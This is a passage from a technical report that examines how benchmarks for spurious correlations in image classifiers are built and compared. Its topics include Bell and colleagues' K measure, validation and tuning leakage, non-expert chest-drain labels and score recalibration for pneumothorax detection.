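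The published values are probably averages per image, not totals for the group, because they are so small. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, the value of 1.32 for Waterbirds means the probability that the reweighted network assigns to the correct label is typically about 3.7 times the ERM network's.

Bell and colleagues designed K to respond to three things:

- how strongly the spurious feature and the label go together
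- how easily the network can learn the spurious feature
- how easily it can learn the real task

Mutual information, which researchers often use to measure spurious correlations, responds only to the strength of the association. For labels y and feature values a, it is:

> I(Y; A) = Σ P(y, a) · log[P(y, a) / (P(y) · P(a))]

The formula doesn't include the images, so it can't account for what a network can detect in them. Bias magnitude has the same limitation. In the two-colour digits from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the mutual information between colour and label is about 0.27 in the combined training data. It would stay the same if a network received only greyscale versions of the digits, because the recorded colours and labels would be unchanged. But the network couldn't use colour, so K should be close to zero. Mutual information also wouldn't change if someone blurred the digits'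 shapes and left their colours clear, although the network would then benefit more from relying on colour.

Bell and colleagues tested this on two datasets they built with the same group sizes as Waterbirds, so the mutual information in the training data is about 0.37 in all three. Citybirds puts the birds in front of urban and rural scenes. Animals vs. Plants contains photographs from Europe and Asia, and the continent is the supposed spurious feature. K is 1.32 for both bird datasets but only 0.22 for Animals vs. Plants, where a simple classifier did no better than chance at recognising the continent.

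Adding noise to the backgrounds of the Waterbirds images lowered K, while adding noise to the birds raised it, even though the birds' outlines remained visible. Mutual information didn't change in either case. These results are good evidence that K depends on what the network can learn.

### What a low K can mean

K is partly circular because it is calculated using reweighting, which is itself a mitigation method. A low K could mean that the spurious feature does little harm, or that it does harm that reweighting doesn't fix. Bell and colleagues recalculated K with Group DRO in place of reweighting and got almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.97. But Group DRO uses the same group labels and also gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly, so both methods could fail for the same reason.

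NICO++ may be an example. Its K is −0.47, which means reweighting made the worst group's correct labels less likely. If a group had ten training images, each would have a weight of about 6,300, so a few images could dominate training. K stayed consistent when Bell and colleagues changed the learning rate and the batch size (the number of images the network processes at once), but they left NICO++ out of the batch-size test because training became unstable.

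K also requires a label for the spurious feature in every image, and it became less reliable when Bell and colleagues deliberately added labelling errors. A hospital that doesn't know which artefact its network uses can't calculate K for that artefact. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* reports that even in standard benchmarks, the group labels don't fully capture the spurious correlations.

### Birds, digits and X-rays on the same scale

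The table gives K for five benchmarks, with the best method in Bell and colleagues' own runs:

| Benchmark | K | Best method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | −0.47 | Focal loss | 37.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | LISA | 71.1% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | LISA | 87.0% |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | Class-balanced loss | 75.1% |
| CelebA | 2.39 | DFR | 87.8% |

Focal loss gives more weight to images that the network finds hard, and class-balanced loss gives more weight to rare classes.

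The best method can change when researchers repeat the experiment. Yang and colleagues had found DFR best on Waterbirds, and focal loss had tied for fifteenth of 19 methods on NICO++. One difference is that Bell and colleagues chose each method's settings using validation images, while Yang and colleagues chose them using test images to get the scores given earlier.

Waterbirds differs from CheXpert by only 0.03 on this scale, but from Colored MNIST by 0.52. Yet researchers planted the correlation in both Waterbirds (birds pasted onto backgrounds) and Colored MNIST (coloured digits), while CheXpert is a set of real chest X-rays. Whether a benchmark is synthetic or real therefore doesn't by itself predict which other benchmarks it will agree with.

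To check whether benchmarks with similar values of K give similar results, Bell and colleagues plotted each benchmark's correlation with the others (Pearson's r) against the difference in K. For Waterbirds, r falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference. On that trend, Waterbirds' correlation with CheXpert should be about 0.43 higher than its correlation with CelebA. The slopes are also fairly steep for CelebA (0.34) and CheXpert (0.33), but close to zero for ImageNetBG, Animals vs. Plants and the text benchmark MultiNLI. They conclude that the last three lack convergent validity.

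Each slope is based on only a few benchmarks, and two of them, Waterbirds and Citybirds, are near copies. They have the same birds and the same K, which probably helps explain why they have the steepest slopes. The result for MultiNLI is weaker still. Bell and colleagues say that K can't be compared between image and text networks, but they had only two text benchmarks, so the slope for MultiNLI must rely on such comparisons.

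### Why the match with CheXpert may be misleading

The task in the CheXpert benchmark is to tell X-rays with any abnormal finding from those without one, and the supposed spurious features are the patient's race and gender, not chest drains. The benchmark's K therefore can't show that Waterbirds is a good substitute for a test with drains.

Yang and colleagues classify CheXpert as having imbalanced classes and imbalanced feature values, but not a spurious correlation. Their results suggest that the class imbalance matters most. Without group labels, reweighting can balance only the classes, and this raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 73.7% on CheXpert but only from 69.1% to 71.9% on Waterbirds. Balancing the groups in CheXpert also balances its classes, so K can be high even if race and gender have little effect.

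Waterbirds and CheXpert can therefore have the same K for different reasons. They also agree poorly on which methods work best when group labels are unavailable, with a correlation of only about 0.13 across 17 methods. Bell and colleagues' comparison assumes that the labels are available, so this result doesn't contradict it, but a hospital without group labels can infer less from a similar K.

CXRMultisite would be a better medical comparison because it is the only one of the four medical datasets in SubpopBench that Yang and colleagues classify as having a spurious correlation. Bell and colleagues did not include it.

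### Choosing a method from the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K for a new dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this by treating each of seven benchmarks in turn as the new dataset, then added Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world.

They compared the chosen method with two simpler choices. Group DRO had the best average over all benchmarks, and resampling had the best average over the valid ones. The last two columns of the table show how many points of worst-group accuracy the closest-benchmark method gained or lost against each:

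| New dataset | Closest benchmark | Difference in K | Method chosen | Against Group DRO | Against resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 1.04 | Class-balanced loss | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 0.03 | Reweighting | +2.1 | −0.3 |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 0.00 | LISA | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | 0.52 | LISA | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST | 0.62 | LISA | −3.6 | −7.7 |
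| NICO++ | MetaShift | 0.65 | Resampling | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 0.00 | Reweighting | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | – | Focal loss | +0.6 | +0.4 |

Bell and colleagues report that using the closest benchmark to choose a method gave the best result on five of the eight datasets. One of the five, NICO++, is a tie, because averaging over the valid benchmarks led to the same method.

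The gains are also small. On average, the method from the closest benchmark scored 0.35 points higher than Group DRO and 0.49 points lower than resampling. Without the loss on MetaShift, it would have scored about 0.5 points higher than resampling. Bell and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between runs. In the SubpopBench results for Waterbirds, the standard deviation was about 1 point for both Group DRO and resampling, so several of the differences could easily be noise.

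Part of the problem is that there are too few benchmarks to choose from. The valid benchmark closest to MetaShift was 0.62 away in K, and the one closest to CelebA was more than 1 away. Even a perfect match in K doesn't guarantee that the same method will be best. Reweighting was best on Citybirds, 2 points ahead of LISA, while LISA was best on Waterbirds by 0.3 points.

The evidence for leaving out the invalid benchmarks before averaging is somewhat better. Doing so changed the recommendation from Group DRO to resampling, which did better on six of nine datasets and by 0.7 points on average. The largest gain was 4.1 points, on MetaShift. Bell and colleagues also found that resampling, reweighting, Group DRO and CRT all had high worst-group accuracy that varied relatively little across benchmarks. For someone with group labels, starting with one of these methods is probably more useful than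 calculating K.

### Other ways to test a benchmark

Recent work judges benchmarks by other criteria, which don't always lead to the same conclusions. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) checks whether models that do better on data like the training set also do better on the shifted test data. This pattern, known as accuracy on the line, is a warning sign in a benchmark meant to penalize shortcuts. The paper found it in most of the leading datasets it examined.

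A model that relies on a spurious feature can still have higher overall test accuracy than one that ignores it if the correlation weakens only slightly. If alignment falls from 95% in training to 85% in the test data, a model that uses only the spurious feature is right 85% of the time and beats a model that ignores it and is right 80% of the time. The order reverses only if alignment falls below 80%. Bell and colleagues look at accuracy within groups, so a dataset where the model using the spurious feature wins overall could still meet their requirement that ERM fail on some group.

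The result can also depend on which environments are available for training. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested existing methods on Colored MNIST environments where colour mostly agreed or mostly disagreed with the label. The methods did badly on an environment with a reversed correlation when no other environment shared that reversal. Adding another environment with a reversed correlation brought the worst accuracy much closer to the rest, but adding one with a weaker version of the usual correlation didn't solve the problem.

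*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* groups benchmarks differently from K. It places Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA together because their spurious features are simple and the correlations change strongly, which should favour methods that use group information. According to the paper, those methods should have more trouble when the differences between training and test data are subtle and involve many features at once. Many differences between hospitals would fit that description. The paper offers this explanation as an interpretation of earlier results and does not test whether rankings agree.

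Small samples can greatly distort such comparisons, as work on other AI benchmarks shows. Across seven models, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.64 between two measures of AI agents' safety, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Bell and colleagues compared more methods than that, but their slopes depend on a similarly small number of benchmarks.

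*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent validity to 56 AI benchmarks and excludes those with unreliable model rankings. *BenchBrowser* (2026) measures agreement between rankings rather than raw scores, and estimates how much disagreement would arise from having few test examples alone. A similar estimate for NICO++ could show how much of its disagreement with Waterbirds comes from the small number of images in its worst group.

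## Are the compared methods given the same information and tuning?

Two methods tested on the same benchmark may have been given different information. Researchers who plant a feature know which group every image belongs to, and they can use this to train a method, choose its settings, or even make predictions. A hospital usually has X-rays and diagnoses but no record of which X-rays show a chest drain, so it may be unable to use the method that scored best.

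### What each method needs to know

| Method | Needs, besides images and diagnoses | When |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | – |
| Reweighting by group, Group DRO | The group of every training image | Training |
| Adversarial training, distance correlation | The spurious feature in every training image | Training |
| IRM | The environment of every training image, such as the hospital | Training |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | A small set with equal groups | Retraining the last layer |
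| JTT, Learning from Failure | Group labels for the validation images | Choosing settings |
| Recalibration by group | The spurious feature in the validation images and in every new image | After training and at the time of use |

A method can be given different information in different experiments and still keep the same name. When group labels are missing, Yang and colleagues use class labels instead, so "Group DRO" targets only the worst-performing class. LISA becomes identical to Mixup, which blends pairs of images without regard to their groups, and the two have the same scores on all 12 datasets.

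Recalibration by group, the method proposed in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, needs the most information at the time of use. An ordinary network gives patients with drains higher scores because pneumothorax was more common among them in the training data. Recalibration converts the scores to what they would be if pneumothorax were equally common in patients with and without drains.

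Suppose 75% of patients with a drain have pneumothorax and 25% of those without one do. Adjusting the scores as if the rate were 50% in both groups means dividing the odds by 3 for patients with a drain and multiplying them by 3 for the others. A score of 0.6 then becomes 0.33 with a drain and 0.82 without. The published method instead fits a curve to each group's validation scores, but the aim is the same. Because the adjustment depends on whether the patient has a drain, someone has to check every new X-ray for one, and a mistake could reverse the answer.

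How much group labels help depends on the benchmark, and an easy benchmark can hide their value. Joshi and colleagues built SpuCoAnimals from ImageNet photographs of birds and dogs, with two spurious correlations involving the background. Worst-group accuracy was 10% to 31% for methods trained without group labels and 37% to 49% for methods trained with them. On Waterbirds with pretrained networks, the best method trained without group labels scored 91.6%, ahead of Group DRO, which uses them, at 85.7%.

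### How choosing settings can give away the answer

Researchers keep the settings that do best on the validation images, so the choice of those images matters. In the two-by-two example at the start of this report, the model that used only the spurious feature won on data like the training set but lost on balanced data. Researchers who tune on balanced images therefore use advance knowledge that the correlation will disappear.

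Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured the effect of this choice. They built DomainBed, a testbed for methods that train on data from several sources and must work on data from a new one. They used it to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on seven datasets, trying 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment. They repeated the whole study three times, including the search for settings, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

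They compared three ways of choosing the settings. The table gives accuracy for ERM and IRM:

| Source of the validation images | Colored MNIST: ERM | Colored MNIST: IRM | All seven datasets: ERM | All seven datasets: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
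| The test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

(The Colored MNIST scores are averages over three test environments, so they aren't comparable with the 66.9% from the original IRM paper.)

IRM was no better than ERM on Colored MNIST when the validation images came from the training environments, but almost 12 points better when they came from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider validation on the test environment a valid way to compare methods. They included it as an "oracle", limited each method to 20 evaluations on the test environment, and did not use those evaluations to decide when to stop training.

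Under all three rules, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM also beat the best previously published averages on the four datasets where the paper compared them. The paper attributes this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips), careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. It notes that other methods might benefit from the same improvements.

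This result is historically important, but it is weaker evidence about spurious correlations than about new data sources in general. Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the link between image and label changes with the environment. In most of the others, the pictures mainly change in appearance, for example from photographs to cartoons. Colored MNIST also accounts for IRM's small lead under the oracle rule. Without that dataset, IRM's average is 1.8 points below ERM's.

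Later work questioned whether DomainBed's stricter rules were fair to the specialised methods. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found that networks with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test data. It argued that many methods score lower in DomainBed because the validation images contain the same spurious correlation as the training images, which leads to poor choices of settings. This is a reasonable defence of the training methods, but it doesn't help someone who has no better validation images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

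How researchers choose settings also affects the baseline. On Waterbirds, Joshi and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 65.7% with plain ERM, 74.9% with data augmentation and 80.1% with their best version. They attribute the poor ERM results in earlier papers to missing augmentation and early stopping. The improvement reduces JTT's lead over ERM from 17 points to 3. However, their early stopping used worst-group accuracy on the validation images, so even this ERM baseline relied partly on group labels.

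### Choosing settings without group labels

Yang and colleagues looked for a rule that needs only the diagnoses. They compared several ways of deciding when to stop training with an oracle that picked the point of best worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost:

| Rule: stop at the highest | Average of six datasets | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift |
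|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the worst class | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| AUROC | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

Worst-class accuracy is easy to calculate and clearly better than overall accuracy here. They conclude that validation may not need group labels if researchers use a good rule.

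This conclusion probably depends on the datasets. The rule gained most where the classes were very unequal, as in CheXpert. MetaShift is the only one of the six datasets classified as having a spurious correlation but no class imbalance, and there the rule gained only 0.4 points over selecting by overall accuracy. The rule would fail in the two-by-two example. The model that uses only the feature gets 95% of the images in each class right, so its worst-class accuracy is also 95%. The rule would therefore select it over the model that recognises the disease.

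### Is a balanced validation set realistic?

The balanced validation set in Waterbirds makes tuning much easier than it would be in practice. A validation set of the same size with the proportions of the training data would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133. If a network's true accuracy on such birds is 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be about 12 points instead of 4. Many of the differences between methods would then be too small to detect.

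Bissoto and colleagues rejected balanced validation data for skin lesions as "unrealistic", because nobody can predict a perfectly unbiased distribution at training time. They instead chose settings on a random part of the biased training data. They also reported an oracle version, which reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.74 for their full pipeline.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* took an approach between these two. Its validation images had the same skew as its training images, but it used the drain labels to calculate AUROC separately for aligned and conflicting images, then chose the settings with the highest harmonic mean of the two AUROCs. The harmonic mean is low if either value is low, so a method can't score well while doing poorly on the conflicting images. This approach doesn't need balanced validation data, but it still needs drain labels and enough conflicting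 images.

### Who decided which X-rays show a drain?

For chest drains, the group labels come from people of varying expertise or from another network.

Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) created NEATX, a widely reused set of drain labels, in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*. Two of them, neither with medical training, studied guidelines and independently labelled 3,709 X-rays from NIH-CXR14. They could mark a drain as certainly present, certainly absent or something in between, and the final set contains the 3,543 images on which both were certain. Their best drain-detection network, trained on these labels, had an AUROC of 0.92 on their own labels and 0.90 on a radiologist's labels, which they had held back until near the end of the study.

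The NEATX X-rays all come from patients labelled as having pneumothorax, so *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) trained a detector on them and used it to label the remaining test images. The detector's AUROC of about 0.9 may not apply to those images, because patients without pneumothorax can have smaller drains, different tubes or drains placed for other reasons.

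Pedersen and colleagues found these automatic labels to be wrong in three of five images. In each of the three, the detector had missed a small drain in an upper corner. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, and these were not a random sample. The three appear in the paper among "standout" images, alongside a grey blank and an X-ray of a skull.

Other researchers have labelled drains in the NIH-CXR14 images differently. Murali and colleagues worked with radiologists to list terms for drains, then searched for those terms in the written reports of another collection. They trained a detector on the results and applied it to NIH-CXR14. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used a radiologist's labels for NIH-CXR14, but two data science students labelled their CheXpert images. The diagnoses in NIH-CXR14 are uncertain too, since Cheplygina and colleagues found at best moderate agreement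 between the original labels and three sets of labels from expert review.

NEATX labels have also been used for training. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician warned a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs) that drains could be a shortcut. The agent trained a drain detector on NEATX and used the detector's predictions for group balancing and adversarial training. The detector had 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy on held-out images, but if those images also came from NEATX, the test included no patients without pneumothorax.

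The share of false alarms that occurred in patients with drains fell from 40% to 19%. Because NIH-CXR14 has no manual drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, this measurement presumably also relies on a drain detector. If the same detector labeled both the training and test images, it could miss the same kinds of drains in both. The model also improved on drain-free images from other hospitals, which is better evidence that the method worked.

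### Discarding the uncertain images

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* used a weaker detector, with an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images. With so few images, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.74 and 0.94. To reduce errors, the researchers kept only X-rays that scored below the 10th percentile or above the 90th percentile of the detector's validation scores. If scores were distributed similarly in the full collection, this discarded about 80% of the images.

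The remaining labels are probably much more accurate than the AUROC suggests, but the drains are also less realistic. Confident predictions are likely to come from X-rays with thick, fully visible tubes or with nothing that looks like a drain. Thin drains, drains partly outside the picture and drains hidden among cables are more likely to get intermediate predictions and be discarded. In the remaining X-rays, the drain is either obvious or absent, much like a planted square.

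Discarding the X-rays on which the detector is unsure makes the feature easier for a network to learn, which should increase the shortcut. It also helps methods that look for an easy feature, and recalibration by group, because the group of each test image is nearly certain. In a hospital, the method would have to handle the discarded X-rays too. Discarding can also strengthen other correlations. If the detector is more confident when a patient has several tubes and cables, the images labelled "drain" will tend to show sicker patients.

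### How wrong group labels contaminate a rare group

Even a small error rate can ruin the labels of a rare group. Take 5,000 invented X-rays with pneumothorax, 95% of them with a drain, and suppose that a detector gets 10% of the drain labels wrong at random:

| | Labelled "drain" | Labelled "no drain" |
|---|---|---|
| Drain (4,750) | 4,275 | 475 |
| No drain (250) | 25 | 225 |
| Total | 4,300 | 700 |

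The group labelled "no drain" now has 700 images, but 475 of them (68%) do show a drain. In the group labelled "drain", fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. The error rates differ this much because there are so many more images with a drain that 10% of them outnumber all the images without one.

If a researcher gives the two labelled groups equal weight, patients without a drain get only 16% of the total weight, instead of the 50% they would get with correct labels, because most of the extra weight goes to mislabelled images. If the same happens among patients without pneumothorax, balancing reduces the alignment from 95% to 84%, rather than to 50%.

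The label errors also distort the score. A network that only detects drains misses every pneumothorax without one, so its true accuracy in that group is 0%, but its accuracy measured with the wrong labels is 68%. A network that recognises 80% of pneumothoraces, with or without drains, still scores 80%, so its measured lead is 12 points instead of 80. On test data with equal groups, the same error rate would raise the first network's score only to 10%.

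Errors in the diagnosis can contaminate a rare group in the same way. Joshi and colleagues changed 0.1% of the class labels in their digit dataset, where 99.5% of each class had the matching background colour. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 74.8% to 56.9%. A mislabelled digit from a large group usually ends up in a rare group of another class, and Group DRO then gives that group more weight.

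### Pretraining and the tuning budget

Differences in pretraining can matter as much as differences in method. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently improved worst-group performance. A new method that uses a recent pretrained network may therefore beat older published results even if the method itself contributes nothing.

Medical networks may also have been pretrained on the test images. MedCLIP, for example, was trained partly on CheXpert, so testing it on CheXpert would not test it on new data. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* chose two foundation models whose documentation did not list the paper's datasets among their training data. It kept these networks fixed, so it could compare only methods that work on the final layers, which excluded adversarial training.

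The number of settings tried also varies. Yang and colleagues tried 16 combinations for each method and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20, while *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* allowed 50 trials for the settings specific to each mitigation method. ERM has no such settings, so it gets little or no extra tuning from this kind of search.

A larger search can find better settings, but it also makes a lucky score more likely. Suppose 20 combinations of settings are equally good and their measured accuracy varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best will appear almost 4 points better than the average. If researchers choose settings by their accuracy on the test images, the reported result includes this luck. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by withholding the test images from the coding agent during its 30 rounds of changes.

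Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee equal computing time either. Joshi and colleagues estimate that JTT takes five to six times as much computing time to train as ERM. A researcher could try at least 80 ERM settings in the time needed for 16 JTT runs.

### What a fair comparison has to report

For each method, including ERM, readers need to know:

- which labels it used besides the diagnosis, on how many images, and whether it needs them for new patients
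- who or what produced those labels, how often they are wrong in patients with and without the disease, and how many uncertain images the researchers discarded
- how strong the correlation was in the validation images, and which metric decided the settings and stopping point
- how many settings the researchers tried, how much computing time this took, and how much the results varied when they repeated the search
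- which network and augmentation it used, and whether the pretraining data included any test images

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that researchers should flag any result selected using test data and state how they limited access to that data. Cheplygina and colleagues think non-expert labels can be useful for training, but warn against using them to claim that one algorithm is better than another. By that standard, ranking methods on drains requires test images that experts have labeled for drains, from patients with and without pneumothorax.

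Comparisons are most useful between methods that a hospital could choose from. For example, a hospital that can afford drain labels for only 500 X-rays needs to know whether DFR with those labels beats ERM tuned on the same 500. It doesn't need to know how either compares with Group DRO trained on 20,000 labeled X-rays.

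## How do the test set and the metric change the verdict?

Changing the test images can change how methods rank, even when they have the same labels and tuning. It can also change the verdict on a single network. In *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024), a baseline network learned to detect pleural effusion in chest X-rays, with patient sex as the spurious feature. Its AUROC was 0.985 on validation images, 0.805 on a balanced test set and 0.458 on an inverted one.

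### Natural, balanced and inverted test sets

A natural test set keeps the correlation found in the hospital's data, so a model's score on it predicts how the model will do on more patients from the same source. A balanced set shows how well the model does when the feature carries no information about the label. An inverted set reverses the correlation, which makes a shortcut easy to detect, but few hospitals will ever have such data.

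Take three invented models trained on data with 95% alignment. Methods A and B both ignore the spurious feature completely:

| Model | Aligned images | Conflicting images | Natural test (95% aligned) | Balanced test | Inverted test (5% aligned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98% | 50% | 96% | 74% | 52% |
| Method A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Method B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Methods A and B both lose to ERM on the natural test and beat it on the inverted test, but only A is good at diagnosis. The balanced test reveals the difference, since A beats ERM by 6 points and B loses to it by 9. Beating ERM on an inverted test is weak evidence of better diagnosis when ERM does so badly on it.

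Whether a hospital should prefer ERM or method A depends on what share of its own patients' images are aligned. ERM performs better when that share is above 62.5%. The balanced test set measures performance at only one share, which may not be close to the hospital's.

The test set can also change conclusions about fairness. Olesen and colleagues found a gap between men and women, but it was no longer significant once both groups had drains equally often in the test set.

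### Lost accuracy or a lost illusory advantage?

In the example, method A scores 16 points below ERM on the natural test, but this isn't a loss of diagnostic ability, because ERM's extra correct answers came from the spurious feature. If the feature is a chest drain, those answers are of little use, because the doctor who inserted the drain already knew about the pneumothorax. Method B's loss of 31 points includes a real loss of diagnostic ability. The natural test score combines the two kinds of loss, so it can't show which one occurred.

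*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that one reference model scored exceptionally well in its planted tests by relying completely on the spurious correlation in the test environment. That model would have transferred very poorly. The paper also compared ERM with methods designed to work across environments. These methods had a significant advantage over ERM only when the planted correlation was extreme and reversed in the test data, and even then they did much worse than ERM trained without the planted correlation.

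If a debiased model scores lower than a model trained on data without the correlation, it has lost real accuracy. When the correlation is a real one, such as with chest drains in X-rays, researchers seldom have such a reference model and usually have to rely on a balanced test set.

### Recalibrating the scores for chest drains

Kina and Petersen, in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, report a case in which the verdict depends heavily on the test images. Their CheXpert training data had 75% alignment, and their balanced test set had only 100 images, 25 from each group. They reported two AUROCs:

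- aligned: pneumothorax cases with a drain against other cases without one
- conflicting: pneumothorax cases without a drain against other cases with one

The table gives averages over ten runs. CDAN is a form of adversarial training, and the last column is the score Kina and Petersen used to rank the methods:

| Method | Aligned AUROC | Conflicting AUROC | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
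| ERM | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 0.806 | 0.452 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| CDAN | 0.691 | 0.675 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| ERM, recalibrated by drain group | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

DFR leads ERM by 19 points on the harmonic mean but by only 2 points on the ordinary mean. Recalibration does best on both, leading ERM by 36 points on the harmonic mean and 12 on the ordinary mean.

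Kina and Petersen overstate the result when they conclude from the 0.226 that the ERM network had fully learned the shortcut. A network that used only drains would have scored 1 on the aligned comparison and 0 on the conflicting one. On SIIM-ACR, another pneumothorax collection, they used the same alignment but 8,460 training images instead of 2,307, and ERM's conflicting AUROC was 0.496. Alignment alone therefore doesn't determine how badly a network does.

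### Is shortcut reliance a calibration error?

Kina and Petersen argue that it is. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the patients it scores at 0.7 have the disease. ERM tends to produce models that are calibrated within each group as well as overall. With 75% alignment and equal classes, a calibrated network will therefore give patients with drains an average score of about 0.75 and the others about 0.25.

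Half of each group in the balanced test set has pneumothorax, so these scores are too high for patients with drains and too low for the others. On this view, the network learned the training data correctly, and the error comes from applying that data's disease rates to new patients. Recalibration corrects this without retraining the network.

The rise from 0.226 to 0.73 supports part of this argument. If the network had learned nothing except drains, all patients in the same drain group would have the same score, and recalibration could not have raised both AUROCs above 0.5. So the scores must have contained other information about the diagnosis, although some of it could have come from other shortcuts.

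Kina and Petersen also connect the argument to a known result in fairness research. When disease rates differ between groups, a model generally can't be calibrated within each group and also give patients with the same diagnosis the same average score in both groups. Adjusting the groups to a common disease rate removes this conflict, but it doesn't guarantee equal average scores, because the disease may be easier to see in one group.

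The results for foundation models fit the argument less well. Recalibrating a classifier built on MedSigLIP lowered its aligned AUROC from 0.893 to 0.757 and raised its conflicting AUROC from 0.568 to 0.874. With MedImageInsight, the conflicting AUROC after recalibration was also well above the aligned one, at 0.893 compared with 0.730. If unequal disease rates had been the only problem, the two AUROCs should have ended up about equal. The correction apparently lowered the scores of patients with drains too far.

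### What shifting the scores can and cannot improve

Both of these AUROCs compare patients with drains to patients without them. They can therefore change a great deal even if the ranking within each group stays the same. Four invented scores show how:

| Patient | Original score | After subtracting 0.5 from the drain group |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 0.7 | 0.2 |
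| Pneumothorax, no drain | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The conflicting comparison is wrong at first, because the sick patient without a drain scores 0.4 and the healthy patient with one scores 0.7. The subtraction lowers the healthy patient's score to 0.2, which makes the comparison correct. The aligned comparison is correct both before and after. The conflicting AUROC rises from 0 to 1, but the model has no new diagnostic ability, because it already ranked the sick patient above the healthy one in each group.

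The change can still be useful. No single threshold classifies all four patients correctly before the subtraction, but a threshold of 0.3 does afterward. A hospital could get the same result from the original scores by using a threshold of 0.8 for patients with drains and 0.25 for the others. Either way, it has to know who has a drain. The subtraction also doesn't change the order of the patients without drains, so it doesn't help a doctor decide which of them to examine first.

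The same reasoning applies to any AUROC. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proved that the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the comparisons within and between groups. With drains, there are four:

> AUROC = w₁ · within the drain group + w₂ · within the no-drain group + w₃ · aligned + w₄ · conflicting

Each weight is the share of all pairs, one case with pneumothorax and one without, that belong to that comparison. For example, w₃ is the share of pneumothorax cases that have a drain multiplied by the share of other cases that don't.

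This makes it possible to estimate what Kina and Petersen's recalibration would do to the overall AUROC on different test sets. Recalibration changes only the aligned and conflicting terms, provided that the fitted curves preserve the order within each group. The aligned AUROC fell by 0.265 and the conflicting one rose by about 0.504, so the overall change would be:

| Test set | Weight of aligned comparison | Weight of conflicting comparison | Change in overall AUROC |
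|---|---|---|---|
| 75% aligned, as in training | 56.25% | 6.25% | −0.12 |
| Balanced | 25% | 25% | +0.06 |
| 25% aligned | 6.25% | 56.25% | +0.27 |

The same correction to the same scores could therefore look harmful, slightly helpful or very effective. Kina and Petersen don't report separate AUROCs for patients with and without drains, so it isn't clear how well their network diagnosed either group before or after recalibration.

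The formula also helps explain why the AUROC for pleural effusion fell to 0.458 on the inverted test. Suppose that 95% of the validation images and 5% of the inverted ones were aligned, and that all three sets had classes of equal size and similar patients. The three published AUROCs then imply values of about 0.99 for aligned comparisons, 0.41 for conflicting ones and, on average, 0.91 for comparisons within the same sex. The network would have been good at detecting effusion among patients of the same sex, even though it scored worse than chance on the inverted set.

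A test set can also leave out cases where a spurious feature would cause errors. In the CheXpert tests by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.81 when half the pneumothorax cases had drains, but changing that share could have moved it anywhere from 0.77 (no drains) to 0.85 (all with drains). No healthy patient in these tests had a drain, so false alarms caused by drains could not lower any of the scores.

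### Why AUROC within each group is not enough

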